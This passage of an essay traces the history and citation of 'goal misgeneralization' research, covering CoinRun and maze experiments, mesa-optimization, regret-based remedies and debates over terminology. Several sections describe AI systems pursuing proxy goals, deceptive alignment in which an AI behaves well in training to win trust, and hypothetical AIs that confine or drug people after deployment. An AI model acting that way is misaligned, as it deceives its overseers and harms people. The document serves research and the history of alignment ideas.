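The 2021 wording holds up well. The CoinRun test put a skilled agent in a changed environment, showed it pursuing a different goal, and counted that outcome separately from incompetence. No earlier reinforcement learning experiment seems to have done all three. An earlier case could still turn up in a paper on another subject, especially since average reward can hide the difference between the two failures, but it would do little to undermine a claim limited to "explicit" demonstrations.

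The ICML wording is easier to dispute because it lacks that protection. It also depends on the restriction to reinforcement learning. If the DeepMind paper's redescription of the classifiers is right, a claim to the first demonstration in machine learning as a whole would be false, though the missing evidence about capability is a fair reason not to accept the redescription.

### Credit to academic and forum predecessors

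The two 2022 papers differ in which of this earlier work they cite.

| Earlier work | ICML paper | DeepMind paper |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2010 | Yes, on proxies and evolution | No |
| The four classifier papers, 2016–2018 | No | Yes, with a description of each |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | No | No |
| de Haan and colleagues, 2019 | No | No |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, on which features models favor | No |
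| D'Amour and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes, on underspecification |
| *Understanding RL Vision*, 2020 | Only in an appendix caption | No |
| Forum posts by Mikulik, Hubinger and Barnett, 2019–2020 | Yes, for the distinction and two experiments | No |

The ICML team names the forum writers who proposed two of its experiments, but cites academic papers mostly for general ideas. The DeepMind team describes the classifier papers individually and leaves out the forum posts that proposed experiments.

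Neither paper mentions causal confusion. This is the most significant gap, because de Haan and colleagues had shown how a misleading correlation can ruin the behavior of systems that act, as well as those that classify. Leaving out *AI Safety Gridworlds* matters less, since its agents failed through incompetence. Laurent Orseau, who joined the ICML paper late, and Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, had both co-written *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

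The 2021 team also discussed *Understanding RL Vision* less in its ICML paper than in its forum post. In the post, jbkjr and Langosco recommended the article and compared its findings with their own at length. The ICML paper cites it only for the observation that it is often hard to tell whether a highlighted part of the screen raises or lowers the critic's estimate.

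## Whom later papers cite for the idea

Twelve documents from 2025 and 2026 roughly show whom researchers now cite for goal misgeneralization. Most came from arXiv searches for the term, and a few came from searches by title. Twelve documents are too few for percentages. The searches were also more likely to find documents that use the 2022 name than those that still use "inner misalignment", which may be more likely to cite RFLO.

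The table covers eight of the twelve documents and records what each cites a work for when it discusses the failure. Three are about trained agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, tests a remedy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the failure in relation to its planning method. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), analyzes the inner workings of a network that solves puzzles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys the science. The other three, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, *Institutional AI* (2026) and *The Veto Variable*, make broader arguments about AI risk.

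| Document | ICML paper | DeepMind paper | RFLO | Forum or blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, February 2025 | The coin example | The term | Inner and outer alignment | No |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, April 2025 | The definition | The definition | No | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, June 2025 | The failure | The failure | The term "mesa-optimizer" | No |
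| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, July 2025 | The term and examples | The term and examples | No | Christiano, Hubinger and Barnett |
| *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, November 2025 | The split between two kinds of failure | No | No | No |
| *Institutional AI*, January 2026 | The experiments | No | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | The failure and the coin example | The failure | No | No |
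| *The Veto Variable*, September 2026 | The demonstrations | Further demonstrations | No | No |

All eight papers cite the ICML paper in these passages, and six also cite the DeepMind paper. None cites the 2021 preprint under its old title. Two cite RFLO, both for its vocabulary.

The other four documents are less informative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both 2022 papers in its references. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) list the DeepMind paper. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses one citation for both goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, which the DeepMind paper carefully distinguishes.

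*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* contains the clearest misplaced credit. It states that Langosco and colleagues proposed a "dichotomy of two dimensions", one for capabilities and one for goals. Mikulik's post *2-D Robustness* is about this distinction, and Langosco and colleagues credit it to Mikulik and RFLO in their ICML paper.

RFLO also introduced the term "deceptive alignment", but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which calls it the risk that most concerns Google DeepMind, cites two works from 2023 for the definition.

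### One arXiv number for two titles

The preprint and the ICML paper share an arXiv number because the team posted the later text as a new version of the earlier one. The number begins with the date of the first version, May 2021, but the page now shows the 2022 title. Someone who takes the year from the number and the title from the page will cite *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a 2021 paper, although no text with that title existed in 2021. Citation databases that identify papers by arXiv number also can't separate the two versions. The absence of the old title from the sample is therefore weak evidence that people have forgotten the preprint.

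The January 2023 revision gave the Langosco et al. paper a third date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* both cite "Langosco et al., 2023" next to DeepMind's 2022 paper. A reader who goes by these dates would wrongly conclude that DeepMind's examples came first.

### Later experiments on the same games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how often training must separate the intended goal from the proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can still do badly at the intended goal. In the cheese maze, these are most of the levels where the cheese is away from its usual corner.

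Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing and scores lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible score on all other levels, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best score may settle on this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it assumes nothing about which goals networks tend to learn.

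The proposed remedy replaces the average score with regret, the gap between what a policy $\pi$ earns on a level $\theta$ and what the best policy would earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores reachable cheese on a level has high regret on that level, however rare such levels are. Training therefore tries to minimize the *largest* expected regret over all mixes of levels. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, the policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. In practice, an adversary program searches for levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and feeds them back into training.

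The team tested this in simplified versions of the two mazes and Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in two of the three games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent the failure. When given exact regret, the most flexible adversary prevented the failure at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But in Keys and Chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's best scores. Those estimates were misleading because agents seldom reach a high score by chance when chests are scarce.

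The method also needs a correct reward on the distinguishing levels and some way to train on them. It would not have helped with the scheduling assistant in the DeepMind paper's story unless someone had anticipated a pandemic and simulated one.

These experiments fill a gap in the 2021 evidence by measuring agents' performance on both the proxy and the true goal. Agents that scored badly on reaching the cheese (the true goal) still scored well on reaching the corner (the proxy), so they had kept their skills.

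The paper is also the most careful in the sample about credit. An appendix gives the origin of each game, crediting Hubinger and Barnett for their proposals, and the reference list dates Hubinger's post correctly. The paper cites a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano for the difference between incompetent failures and competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and RFLO is not in its reference list. David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the ICML paper.

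Other follow-ups also tested agents on levels where the coin had been moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A script that ignored the screen and cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, so nearly all of the agent's apparent success came from running into coins by chance. An agent trained with a method called ACE got it in 65.42%, about 10 points above the script, while the standard agent was less than 4 points above it. But the ACE agent had kept learning in the test levels, though without reward information, so they were no longer unfamiliar.

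Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its performance. But methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask triggered requests only after it had made mistakes. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin, which would explain why moving the coin did not itself trigger a request. This is consistent with the DeepMind team's test with an invisible coin.

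*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplified the maze with two objects, cutting a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. It measures an agent's preference by which object the agent picks up first. It also reports capability, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches an object before time runs out. The random agent takes 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent.

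*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) takes its definition from Langosco and colleagues but changes the conditions. In its version, the failure requires either training that is too uniform or a proxy for the intended goal, whereas the 2021 preprint required both varied training and a proxy.

### What became of "mesa-optimization"

RFLO's vocabulary stayed in use after the term "goal misgeneralization" appeared, especially in surveys and teaching. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits Hubinger and colleagues with the first definition of inner alignment and repeats their definition of a mesa-optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) still explains the subject in terms of inner alignment, mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment, with human evolution as its example. It adds that a mesa-optimizer could arise in any flexible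 model trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network step by step), even one that only predicts the next word.

Researchers who study transformers, the networks behind most language models, gave "mesa-optimization" a narrower technical use. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that a trained transformer solves a small optimization problem while it reads its input. Suppose each item in a sequence follows from the last by the same unknown linear rule, $x_{i+1} = Wx_i$. The network can estimate $W$ by minimizing its squared error on the items so far. One step of gradient descent, starting from $W = 0$ with step size $\eta$, gives the prediction

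$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{i<t} x_{i+1}\,(x_i^\top x_t).$$

This is a weighted sum of earlier items, in which an item counts for more if the one before it resembles the current one. A simple attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, can compute such a sum. The 2023 paper also designs a "mesa-layer" that solves the least-squares problem optimally in one layer, whereas the mesa-optimizers it discusses earlier generally needed many layers.

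*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training does lead a one-layer linear transformer to this single step of gradient descent if the first items of the sequences meet a certain condition. A stricter condition is necessary and sufficient for the resulting mesa-optimizer to recover the true distribution.

The network's internal objective here is to predict the sequence well, which is also what training rewards. Such a mesa-optimizer can make inaccurate predictions, but nothing suggests that it has a competing goal. This supports the ICML paper's distinction between mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization.

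Research on planning is closer to what RFLO describes, and it credits RFLO. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) cites RFLO for mesa-optimizers and both 2022 papers for the failure that a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal could cause. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to plan.

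Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network stores its intended moves in particular channels, which are grids of internal values laid over the board. A high value on a square in the "right" channel means a box there will move right. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it.

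To test this account, the team wiped the stored values of 59 path channels at each step. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the 37 channels that seemed to hold no plan. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference.

RFLO's skeptics could still question whether this counts as a search over plans scored by an explicit objective, but it is much better evidence of learned planning than anything available in 2019. The network plans toward the goal it was trained on, so it is not an example of misgeneralization.

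### Objections to the new name

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 forum post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the term. He imagined two AIs that both tell people jokes and buy them flowers in training. One pursues a distorted concept of happiness, and once it is powerful it locks people in cells and drugs them with opiates. The other has a mixture of desires, for things such as energy and memory, that happened to produce kindness in training. Later the balance between these desires shifts, and the AI spends most of the universe's resources on satisfying them.

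Soares argued that designers must correct the concept in the AI with the distorted concept, but must first get the AI with mixed desires to care about one concept at all. He thought "misgeneralization" fit the mixed case especially badly. Primates that invent condoms never had the concept of genetic fitness as a goal, so they are not misapplying it. Soares also worried that people would expect smarter AI to fix the problem, when an AI may understand perfectly well what humans mean by "happy" and still not pursue it.

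Steven Byrnes replied that "generalization" can simply mean that the AI was trained in some situations and then acted in others, without describing anything the AI does in its head. He took "mis" to express the programmer's judgment of the result. Another reader thought the word still implied a natural, correct way to generalize and suggested "malgeneralization", but conceded that people might read this as short for "malicious generalization".

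One of the ICML paper's authors replied that only the AI with mixed desires is a case of goal misgeneralization, because the AI that drugs people still does well on its training objective, which means its reward was misspecified. The author called the definition "flawed in many ways", partly because it applies the reward function to situations outside training, but knew of no alternative without similarly serious flaws.

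The replies are right about the definitions, since both 2022 papers identify goals by behavior. Soares is still right about remedies, because a name based on behavior groups together systems that need different repairs. One commenter noted that the two AIs resemble different types of pseudo-alignment in RFLO, and suspected that simplifying RFLO's list of failures had lost some distinctions.

The older terms, "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment", were no clearer. In another forum post, Shah described a short quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the quiz, an AI writes software changes, and during training human programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After deployment, the AI confines people to farms where they must approve useless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. When Shah added that the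 AI had known it was in training and had written useful changes to win trust, almost everyone called it inner misalignment. But the added detail is compatible with the original story, so the researchers should have found the original at least ambiguous.

Shah concluded that "inner" and "outer" are useful for structuring a plan to build aligned AI, but often confusing as labels for failures. To apply the labels, someone must decide what reward the programmers would have given on the farms, which never came up in training. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because its reward is a program whose output is obvious for every level. A commenter thought the deeper problem was that such a hypothetical reward cannot affect the trained model, as Koch and Langosco had described in 2021. Another defended the distinction for systems rewarded only for their outward behavior. On that view, both stories are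 inner misalignment because the AI was never rewarded for doing something the programmers didn't want.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, a post by Richard Ngo, had proposed sorting failures by their main cause, either wrong rewards in training or the model's inductive biases. Shah thought this was an improvement but noted that many failures have no single main cause. Alex Turner rejected the division as a strategy, according to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023). He argued that each step of writing a loss function that captures what people want, training on it, and making the AI care about nothing else adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

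### Whether publication moved the credit

Formal publication may have drawn credit away from the forum writers. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* credits the ICML paper with a distinction that that paper had taken from earlier writing. *Institutional AI* cites only the ICML paper for CoinRun, the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, although that paper names Hubinger and Barnett as the sources of the last two.

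But peer review can't explain most of the pattern. Documents from as late as November 2026 still cite the DeepMind paper as an arXiv preprint, and RFLO is one too. If peer review made the difference, the two should be cited about equally often, but six of the eight documents in the table cite the DeepMind paper for the failure and none cites RFLO for it.

Researchers mostly seem to cite whatever they use. Those who use the term "goal misgeneralization" or the coin example cite the 2022 papers, and those who write about mesa-optimizers cite RFLO. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt environments first proposed on forums, and they credit those proposals.

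The sample can't fully separate this explanation from the effect of being on arXiv. The forum posts of 2019 and 2020 contained no experiments and did not use the current name, so later researchers would have had less reason to cite them even if they had been on arXiv. Earlier sources can also drop out gradually when researchers cite only what they use. Someone who needs the distinction between capabilities and goals can find it in the ICML paper and cite that, without following its references back to Mikulik.
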